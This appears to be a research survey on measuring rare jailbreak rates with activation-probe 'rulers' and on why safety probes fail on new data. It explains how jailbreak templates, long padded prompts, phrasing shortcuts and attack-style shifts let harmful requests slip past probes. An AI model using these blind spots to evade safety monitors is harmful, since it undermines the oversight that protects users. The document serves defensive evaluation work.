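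Measuring recall to within 10% takes about 600 labelled jailbreaks, which can come from a collection where jailbreaks are common. Reaching the same precision by labelling random traffic would take about a million labels. This reduction in labels depends on leakage being well below 14 in a million.

A change in attack style could mislead researchers. If attackers switched from PAIR to GCG while the true failure rate stayed at 100 in a million, high probe scores could drop from 25 to 14 in a million. Researchers using the old constant would then report a 44% fall in jailbreaks.

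Labelling 100 recent GCG jailbreaks would be enough for a standard test to detect a fall in recall from 0.25 to 0.14 about four times out of five. Fiedler similarly recommends measuring a judge's error rates on each model, and putting a confidence interval on the difference, before using one judge calibration for several models. Sharing the calibration requires an interval that includes zero, but such an interval does not show that sharing is safe. The check also requires some of the labelling that sharing was meant to avoid.

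In Fiedler's simulations, correcting a judge's verdicts with a shared calibration sometimes made comparisons between two models worse than using the raw verdicts. This happened when the judge was weak and its quality differed considerably between the models.

### Recalibrating with few labels

If the new corpus differs only in its failure rate, researchers can adjust the old calibration instead of fitting a new one. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) applies the old calibration, then corrects for the new rate. For example, suppose a score meant a 50% chance of failure in a corpus where 10% of inputs failed. If the rate falls to 0.1%, the odds fall by a factor of 111, and the same score means a chance of about 0.9%. This correction wouldn't be enough for the move to GCG if the scores within each class shifted too.

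#### Prediction-powered inference

If the labels come from a random sample of the new population, prediction-powered inference is well suited to a ruler that may have stopped working, because its confidence intervals are valid however poor the predictions are (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023, *Prediction-Powered Inference*).

*PPI++* (2023) adds a number λ that controls how much the predictions count. In our setting, the estimate is

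failure rate in the sample + λ × (share above the threshold in all data − share above it in the sample)

Suppose a random sample of 1,316 GCG attacks includes 100 jailbreaks, a rate of 7.6%. In the sample, 1.52% of attacks score above the threshold, compared with 1.06% of all GCG attacks. The sample probably has too many jailbreaks by chance, so the method lowers the estimate to 7.2%. This uses λ = 0.93, which is about the best value if only jailbreaks score above the threshold. If the ruler no longer detects jailbreaks, the best λ is close to zero and the method reduces to ordinary counting.

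As before, though, the ruler saves little labelling, about 13% under these assumptions with a recall of 0.14. A lower threshold would save more if it caught more jailbreaks without also catching many failed attacks.

#### Using the ruler to choose what to label

Researchers can reduce the number of labels they need further by sampling high-scoring inputs more often and correcting for this in the estimate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year, estimating the share of views that go to policy-violating content. An item's probability of selection depends on its number of views and a risk score, and a language model labels the selected items. The system divides each item's weight in the estimate by its probability of selection,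 so an item ten times as likely to be selected counts one tenth as much.

The risk score affects only which items are chosen. If it becomes less accurate, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased. A ruler used this way could move to a new attack corpus without a calibration constant.

The following calculation illustrates the possible reduction in labels for a failure rate of one in 10,000 and a target error of 10%. It divides traffic at the threshold, samples each side at random, and splits the labels between them as efficiently as possible.

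| Recall | Benign leakage | Labels needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No ruler | – | 1,000,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 777,000 |
| 0.50 | 1% | 599,000 |
| 0.90 | 1% | 168,000 |

A threshold that catches a quarter of failures saves about 22% of the labels, because most of the uncertainty comes from failures below it. A lower threshold that catches 90% of failures saves 83%, despite ten times the leakage. If that threshold caught only 50% of failures on a new kind of attack, researchers would need many more labels, but the estimate would remain unbiased.

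This only works if every input has a known, positive chance of being labelled. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) explains that a classifier can be confidently wrong about whole clusters of a rare class that were missing from its first labelled examples. A new attack style could easily form such a cluster. The Pinterest system guards against this by adding a small constant to every risk score, so even content that looks safe has some chance of being selected.

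The labels also need to be accurate. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content violates a policy and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the content it flags does not violate the policy.

In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) let the predictions improve as labels arrive. Their method uses all previous labels to choose the next item, then corrects for each item's chance of selection. They prove that the estimate is unbiased for any number of labels. With this method, researchers could refit a ruler's direction on a new attack style while measuring that style's success rate. Wu and colleagues found that the confidence intervals were sometimes too narrow when there were few labels, so they added a correction that widens them.

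### A fair test of transfer

A fair test would fix the direction, threshold and constant on one corpus, then use them to estimate the failure rate in another before anyone counts its failures. Researchers should repeat the test with several attack styles as the new corpus, because one result can't establish whether an error of 40% is typical. As with a split of the PAIR corpus, variants of the same behaviour should not appear in both sets.

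Researchers should compare several rulers, including the guard model's own "unsafe" probability and a random direction. If the random direction does as well as PC1, the test isn't measuring the quality of the direction.

The direction also needs a separate test. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) labels up to 200 items from each of ten score ranges to learn how scores relate to the true classes. Sampling GCG responses the same way would show whether the share of jailbreaks still rises with the score, including below the threshold.

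Every method that uses new labels should get the same random sample of, say, 100 or 500 responses, and the other labels should stay hidden until the estimates are final. One of the methods should be to report the sample's own failure rate. Researchers often vary the failure rate by randomly removing failures or harmless inputs, but as González and colleagues point out, this creates only label shift. The test therefore also needs new attack styles and a fresh set of ordinary queries to measure leakage.

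## How rulers and probes fail on new data

When the attacks changed from PAIR-style to GCG-style, *SCARCE*'s old calibration constant gave estimates about 40% too low. Probes in other studies have failed worse, and for several reasons. Some rank new inputs in the wrong order, while others rank them correctly but have the threshold in the wrong place.

Accuracy at a fixed threshold doesn't distinguish a probe whose scores have all shifted from one that no longer separates failures from harmless inputs. Suppose harmless inputs score 1, 2 and 3, failures score 5, 6 and 7, and the threshold is 4. If every score falls by 4 on a new corpus, the probe flags nothing and its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. Every failure still outscores every harmless input, so moving the threshold to 0 fixes the problem. A probe that gave both groups the same scores would also be 50% accurate, but no threshold could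 fix it.

### Attacks that a probe ranks wrongly

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of ordering in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts and recorded whether each of five open-weight models complied. They then fitted probes to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict which attempts would succeed. On new attempts using the same 35 methods, the probes were over 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

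To test the probes on new attacks, Kirch and colleagues left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn. Mean accuracy on the missing method was typically under 70%, and the probes often did worse than guessing. Accuracy on new methods was consistently higher only for a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning.

On a balanced test set, a misplaced threshold alone can't push a probe's accuracy below 50%. As long as successful attempts tend to score higher than failed ones, the probe flags a larger share of the successes than of the failures wherever the threshold lies, so its accuracy stays above 50%. Accuracy below 50% means this order has reversed, at least around the threshold. This doesn't hold if the test set is unbalanced. If an attack works 30% of the time, a probe that flags every attempt is only 30% accurate, however well it ranks them.

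Small test sets may also explain some of the worst results. On Llama-3.2-3B, the most successful attack worked on 14% of prompts, or about 42 out of 300. A balanced test set would contain 84 attempts, so the accuracy would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

#### Harmful requests from other benchmarks

A later paper, *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), found much larger drops in accuracy without changing the attack method. The researchers trained probes to distinguish harmful requests in either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions from harmless instructions in the Alpaca dataset. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on held-out examples from the same datasets, but 0% to 43% on two other sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench.

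Each of those two sets contains only harmful requests, so accuracy on them is just recall at a fixed threshold. The paper also reports the probes' results on Dolly, another set of harmless instructions, so readers can compare how often each probe flagged harmful and harmless text. The table gives the results for two of the seven models.

| Model | Harmful training set | Harmless Dolly prompts flagged | HarmBench requests flagged | AdvBench requests flagged |
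| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

In the last row, the probe flagged harmless prompts more than ten times as often as harmful ones. Across all 14 combinations of model and training set, nine probes flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench, and five flagged a larger share of Dolly than of AdvBench. Lowering every score by the same amount can't produce this pattern. These probes ranked harmless and harmful prompts in the wrong order near the threshold, although we can't infer the order elsewhere from one threshold.

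The probes may have learned the form of the text. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of instructions, so a probe can separate them by recognizing questions. Most HarmBench and AdvBench requests are instructions, so such a probe would classify them as harmless.

Wang, Wei and colleagues tested whether probes trained to detect harmful requests rely on phrasing. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts, but at most 17% after GPT-4o rephrased them without changing their meaning. This is strong evidence that the probes relied heavily on phrasing. However, their training data included no harmless prompts with that phrasing, so the test doesn't rule out that they had also learned something about harm.

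Three of the models had the information needed to do better. When asked directly, they correctly classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four datasets, two of harmful prompts and two of harmless ones.

### Thresholds that shift between harmless corpora

Text that contains no failures can still reveal a problem with a probe's threshold. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, fitted two linear probes to Vicuna-7B, at layers 16 and 8. They set each probe's threshold so that 1% of 805 general instructions would exceed it, then measured how much harmless text from other sources exceeded it.

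| Harmless text | Flagged by the layer-16 probe | Flagged by the layer-8 probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General instructions | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| JailbreakBench's harmless prompts | 26% | 7% |
| OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal | 15% | 1% |

The small excess in the first row is unsurprising, because the threshold was set by only eight prompts (1% of 805), which makes it imprecise. Noise can't explain the 26%, which has a 95% interval of about 18% to 35% with 100 prompts.

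JailbreakBench wrote each harmless prompt as a counterpart to a harmful one, so the harmless prompts share topics and wording with real attacks. Someone using the score to measure closeness to failure might want them to score higher than a request for a recipe. But when the score is used to estimate failure probabilities, every harmless prompt above the threshold counts as leakage.

A small change in the mix of traffic could therefore look like an increase in failures. Suppose 1% of general instructions and 26% of borderline prompts exceed the threshold. If borderline prompts go from 0% to 4% of traffic, the share of prompts above it doubles from 1% to 2%, even if the model never fails.

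### Long texts

Google DeepMind found a different problem when it developed probes to detect users asking its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, which they made by surrounding a request with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

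The probes give each token a score and differ in how they combine these scores. The table compares five probes trained on short prompts with one trained on both short and long prompts.

| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average (attention probe) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
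| Highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Sum of 20 maximum scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average over 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Learned weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging over tokens dilutes short passages, so a 200-token request has only about 0.02% of the weight in a 900,000-token prompt. The plain-average probe flagged 0.9% of the long attacks and 0.5% of the long harmless prompts, so at its threshold it hardly distinguished them.

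Taking the maximum score across positions avoids dilution, but longer harmless prompts have more chances to produce a high score. If each position in a harmless prompt has an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a 500-token prompt causes a false alarm 0.05% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

Averaging over short windows of tokens and taking the highest average kept both errors low. Kramár and colleagues chose this probe for further experiments because it clearly outperformed the earlier designs, and because a variant with a lower overall error had much more uncertain results. It did almost as well as the probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train. Researchers can therefore fix the length problem, but they have to know about it before choosing how to combine the tokens.

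*SCARCE*'s jailbreak rulers use the average of the guard model's hidden states over all tokens. The responses in *SCARCE* are far shorter than a million tokens, so any dilution from this averaging should be much milder than at that length. A ruler calibrated on short responses could still fail if attackers or users began to get longer ones.

### Reading only the last token

Many probes avoid averaging by using only the last token of the prompt, but a harmful request near the start may have little effect on that token's hidden state. Doda (2026) tested this in *Before the Last Token* with the same harmful requests, both plain and inside jailbreak templates, which add material such as role play or extra instructions.

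The probes were trained only on plain harmful and harmless prompts. Each probe compresses the hidden state to 64 numbers before classifying it. XSTest, in the last column, consists of safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a Python process.

| Model | Plain harmful requests missed | Same requests in templates missed | Safe XSTest prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
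| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 23.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| OLMo3-7B | 5.0% | 36.4% | 36.0% |

Because the requests are the same, the templates must have caused the extra misses. Lowering the threshold would catch more wrapped requests but also flag more safe prompts, and the false-positive rate was already high. Widening the bottleneck from 64 to 1,024 numbers raised detection of wrapped requests by 6 points for Llama, barely changed it for Mistral and lowered it by 8 points for OLMo3.

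Doda also applied the same probes at earlier tokens. In every missed prompt where software could locate the original request, the probe gave a high score at that request. He concludes that the evidence was present earlier in the prompt but that the probe could no longer detect it at the end. The high scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because every XSTest prompt also had at least one token above the threshold. A probe trained on final tokens may give unreliable scores at other tokens.

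Modelling the whole sequence worked much better. Doda fitted one hidden Markov model to harmful prompts and another to harmless prompts. These models describe how hidden states change from token to token. The score is the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods, averaged over tokens. Although the training data contained no templates, this method flagged 97% to 98% of wrapped requests and only 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts.

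The evaluation sets include no harmless requests inside the same templates, so the sequence models may have partly detected the templates. Longer prompts and unusual instructions could produce sequences unlike those from ordinary harmless requests. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool and lists jailbreaks of controlled length as future work.

### Moving to another model

A probe's weights apply to the coordinates of one model's hidden states, and there is no reason to expect a separately trained model to use its coordinates in the same way. The hidden states of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B both have 4,096 numbers per token, so a probe fitted to one model would run on the other without an error, but its scores would probably be meaningless.

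Huang and colleagues tried hidden states as an alternative input for ProbGuard, their predictor of unsafe responses. They trained this version on Qwen3-8B and marked it as inapplicable to Llama3 and Gemma2. They say it doesn't transfer, which is reasonable given how hidden states work, but they report no scores for the other two models that would show how badly a transferred probe does.

ProbGuard uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. It translates those tokens into its own vocabulary so that different models share one input format. After being trained only on Qwen3-8B, ProbGuard had a mean squared error of 0.014 on Qwen3-8B, 0.023 on Llama3 and 0.004 on Gemma2. These results suggest that the link between early output and later harm is similar across the three models, even though their hidden states are not interchangeable.

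*SCARCE* uses a guard model's hidden states, which also puts every target model's responses in the same coordinates. The direction would therefore still be meaningful if the target model were replaced, although the calibration constant could change. Replacing the guard model would require a new ruler, except perhaps when the two guard models are closely related, since the study of distilled models mentioned earlier found that probes can transfer from a base model to its distilled version.

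### Scores that track something other than danger

A probe can work well on its original data by measuring something that correlates with danger in that data. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested for this by checking whether their probes could separate two harmless corpora. A probe that measures only danger should do little better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5), unless one corpus comes closer to causing harm than the other.

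The layer-8 probe mostly detected the source or topic of a text. It separated the harmless corpora with an AUROC of 0.866, but separated harmful from harmless prompts within one benchmark with an AUROC of only 0.643. The layer-16 probe detected harm much better, with an AUROC of 0.933, but it still responded strongly to where a text came from, separating the harmless corpora with an AUROC of 0.792.

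#### Harmful content and the chance of failure

Harmfulness is also different from closeness to failure. Huang and colleagues compared the outputs of existing linear probes with the share of sampled continuations that were unsafe. Across three models and three datasets, the probes' mean squared error was between 0.43 and 0.62. Always predicting a 50% chance of failure would have done better, because its squared error cannot exceed 0.25.

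A likely explanation is that the probes recognized harmful requests that the models would usually refuse. A probe could rank harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly and still greatly overestimate the chance of an unsafe response. Recalibration could correct the average prediction, but the probe still couldn't distinguish between two equally harmful requests if the model refuses only one.

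#### Output confidence

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) considers the model's own confidence as a competing explanation for its probes' results. The probes predict per-token loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. This loss measures prediction error rather than safety, but it allows an exact test of what information hidden states contain beyond the output.

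A model's loss is usually higher when it is uncertain. A probe that measured only uncertainty would therefore correlate with loss, even though anyone could get the same information from the output probabilities. Partial correlation removes this shared part. With x for the probe score, y for the loss and z for uncertainty, the formula for a single control is

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

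Suppose the probe and the loss have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of 0.7 with uncertainty. The partial correlation between the probe and the loss, controlling for uncertainty, is (0.5 − 0.49)/0.51, or about 0.02, so uncertainty accounts for almost all of the probe's apparent success.

On GPT-2 124M, the raw rank correlation between probe and loss was 0.514. It fell to 0.289 after Carmichael controlled for the probability of the most likely token and the length of the hidden-state vector. Also controlling for output entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens, reduced it to 0.211. Across 14 models, the first two controls removed an average of 60% of the raw correlation, ranging from 44% to 76%.

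The remaining signal depended heavily on the model. The Pythia models share one training procedure, yet those with 24 layers and 16 attention heads had partial correlations of about 0.10, while six other configurations ranged from 0.21 to 0.38. A probe design that works on one model may therefore measure little beyond confidence in another, even after refitting.

Carmichael also reports that a probe fitted to Wikipedia text transferred successfully to question answering without retraining. The probe flagged 20% of cases and caught about one in eight errors that a confidence monitor missed, though it is unclear whether that figure is a share of the missed errors or of all errors. Flagging a random 20% of cases would catch about one in five of the missed errors, so catching one in eight of them isn't evidence that the probe helps. The result would be more impressive if the figure were a share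 of all errors.

#### Captions that describe the scene

Another example comes from image-based safety scores for simulated driving. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, studied a score built from CLIP, the network that maps images and text into one shared space. For each camera frame, the method takes the average similarity to four captions describing safe driving and subtracts the average similarity to four captions describing danger. It then converts the difference m into a confidence value:

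κ = |2σ(100m) − 1|

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because of the absolute value, differences of 0.02 and −0.02 both give κ = 0.76, so a clearly dangerous frame gets the same confidence as a clearly safe one. This rarely mattered in the main test, where m was positive for 99% of the frames from the driver's view.

The confidence value seemed to give early warning of collisions. Across 130 collisions in a racing simulation, it began to fall about 20 steps before contact. Matching the frames by distance and direction to the nearest obstacle didn't remove the effect. The policies driving the cars had no access to the confidence value, so they couldn't have caused the pattern by reacting to it.

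But the score fell by 1.37 standard deviations when obstacles were far away and by only 0.34 when they were near, with an interval that included zero. A hazard detector's score should fall more when obstacles are near. Tetteh and Fleming propose that the score mainly measures how much the image looks like a racing car on a track, which all eight captions describe. A car that is about to crash has often already turned away from the track, so the image stops matching the captions before the obstacle comes into view.

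Tests with different captions supported this explanation. A score using only the direction that all eight captions share kept 73% of the effect. Negating the four safe captions only reduced the fall from 0.53 to 0.51 standard deviations. Using captions about unrelated scenes reversed the fall.

The fall in the score also depended on the camera view. With the same trajectories and contacts, the score in the racing simulation fell clearly only from the driver's view. In another simulated environment, it fell only from overhead. Someone who validated the score with one view could lose the warning by moving the camera, even though the danger would be the same.

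Better driving wouldn't prove that the score detected hazards either. In a separate experiment, Tetteh and Fleming trained driving policies with the real confidence value or a constant. Catastrophe rates differed by 1.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.71).

### Where transfer worked

Some probes transfer well to new data. Doda's final-token probes flagged 99.2% to 99.8% of AdvBench requests and 96.2% to 100% of HarmBench requests. The probes in an earlier study, *False Sense of Security*, failed on the same benchmarks. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the last token of the prompt, but the earlier study's better probe for that model caught only 42% of AdvBench requests and 29% of HarmBench requests.

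The difference most likely comes from the training data. Wang, Wei and colleagues found similar failures at the first, middle and last layers, and replacing the support vector machine with logistic regression or a small neural network didn't help much on the rewritten harmless prompts. Doda used a different collection of harmful and harmless prompts, which may have made phrasing a less reliable shortcut. Training both kinds of probe on both collections would test this explanation.

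High recall on AdvBench and HarmBench is fairly easy to achieve because the requests are openly harmful. In *False Sense of Security*, a naive Bayes classifier that counted words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy within the original datasets, usually above 95%. In Doda's study, the probes with near-perfect recall also flagged 23% to 36% of the safe prompts in XSTest. They transferred well between sets of plain harmful requests but were much worse at separating harmful requests from safe ones with similar words.

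In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations and found that the probes generalized well to real data from other sources. This is a harder test of transfer than holding out part of one dataset. But the subject of an interaction, such as a medical emergency, often shows whether it is high-stakes. A probe could therefore do well by recognizing subjects, even if it couldn't tell which of two dangerous requests the model is more likely to answer.

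The Gemini probes were tested on harder cases, including legitimate cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks and long conversations that become malicious only gradually. The selected probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but on 6.7% of the legitimate security questions. It missed 8.6% of short attacks and 26% of attacks spread over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. Its good results on long prompts didn't extend to these other kinds of new data.

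The successes therefore relied partly on easier comparisons, especially when the harmless examples were ordinary instructions. They still show that a direction can stay useful on a new dataset. For estimating rare failures, the more relevant test compares successful attacks with failed ones and with similar-looking harmless text, because these are the inputs likely to fall on the wrong side of a threshold.

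### Checks for each kind of failure

A single accuracy figure on a new benchmark can hide all of these problems. Separate checks are more informative, and most need few examples.

| Possible problem | Check | Result that would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong order | Compute the AUROC for failures and harmless inputs from the same new source | The AUROC is near or below 0.5 |
| Misplaced threshold | Measure the share above the threshold in several harmless corpora | The shares differ widely |
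| Length | Add the same harmless text to both failures and harmless inputs | Error rates change as the text gets longer |
| Token position | Put harmful and harmless requests into the same templates | The scores follow the template more than the request |
| Different model | Score labelled texts using the new model's hidden states | The AUROC falls |
| Corpus detection | Compare harmless corpora that differ in style but not in risk | The probe separates them well |
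| Phrasing | Change the harmful content but keep the sentence structure | The score barely changes |
| Output confidence | Control for the model's output probabilities | Most of the correlation disappears |

The threshold check needs especially few prompts. Suppose a researcher expects 1% of harmless prompts to exceed the threshold and tests 20 prompts from a new source. If the true share is 26%, at least three will exceed it 92% of the time. If the share really is 1%, that will happen in only about one test in 1,000. Twenty prompts are far too few to measure the tiny leakage that matters for rare failures, but they would have revealed the problem with the layer-16 probe.

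Checking whether the probe ranks inputs in the right order takes somewhat more labels. With 50 failures and 50 harmless inputs, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06, small enough to distinguish a useless probe from one with an AUROC of 0.7. A good AUROC doesn't guarantee low leakage at a strict threshold. If the AUROC is good but the error rates are bad, the researcher can keep the direction and choose a new threshold, whereas a poor AUROC means the direction has to change.

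A simple text classifier is a useful baseline for all of these checks. If counting words works as well as the probe on a new corpus, the classes are too easy to tell apart for the test to show what the hidden states add. None of these checks covers inputs optimized to fool a particular probe, which can succeed even when the probe passes every ordinary test.

For *SCARCE*'s rulers, the most important control is the guard model's own "unsafe" probability. A researcher could collect responses to which the guard model gives nearly the same probability, have people label them, and test whether PC1 still ranks the true jailbreaks higher. Human labels are necessary because the guard model would give almost all of these responses the same label. If PC1 can't separate the jailbreaks from the rest, the hidden states add nothing to the guard model's output for those responses.
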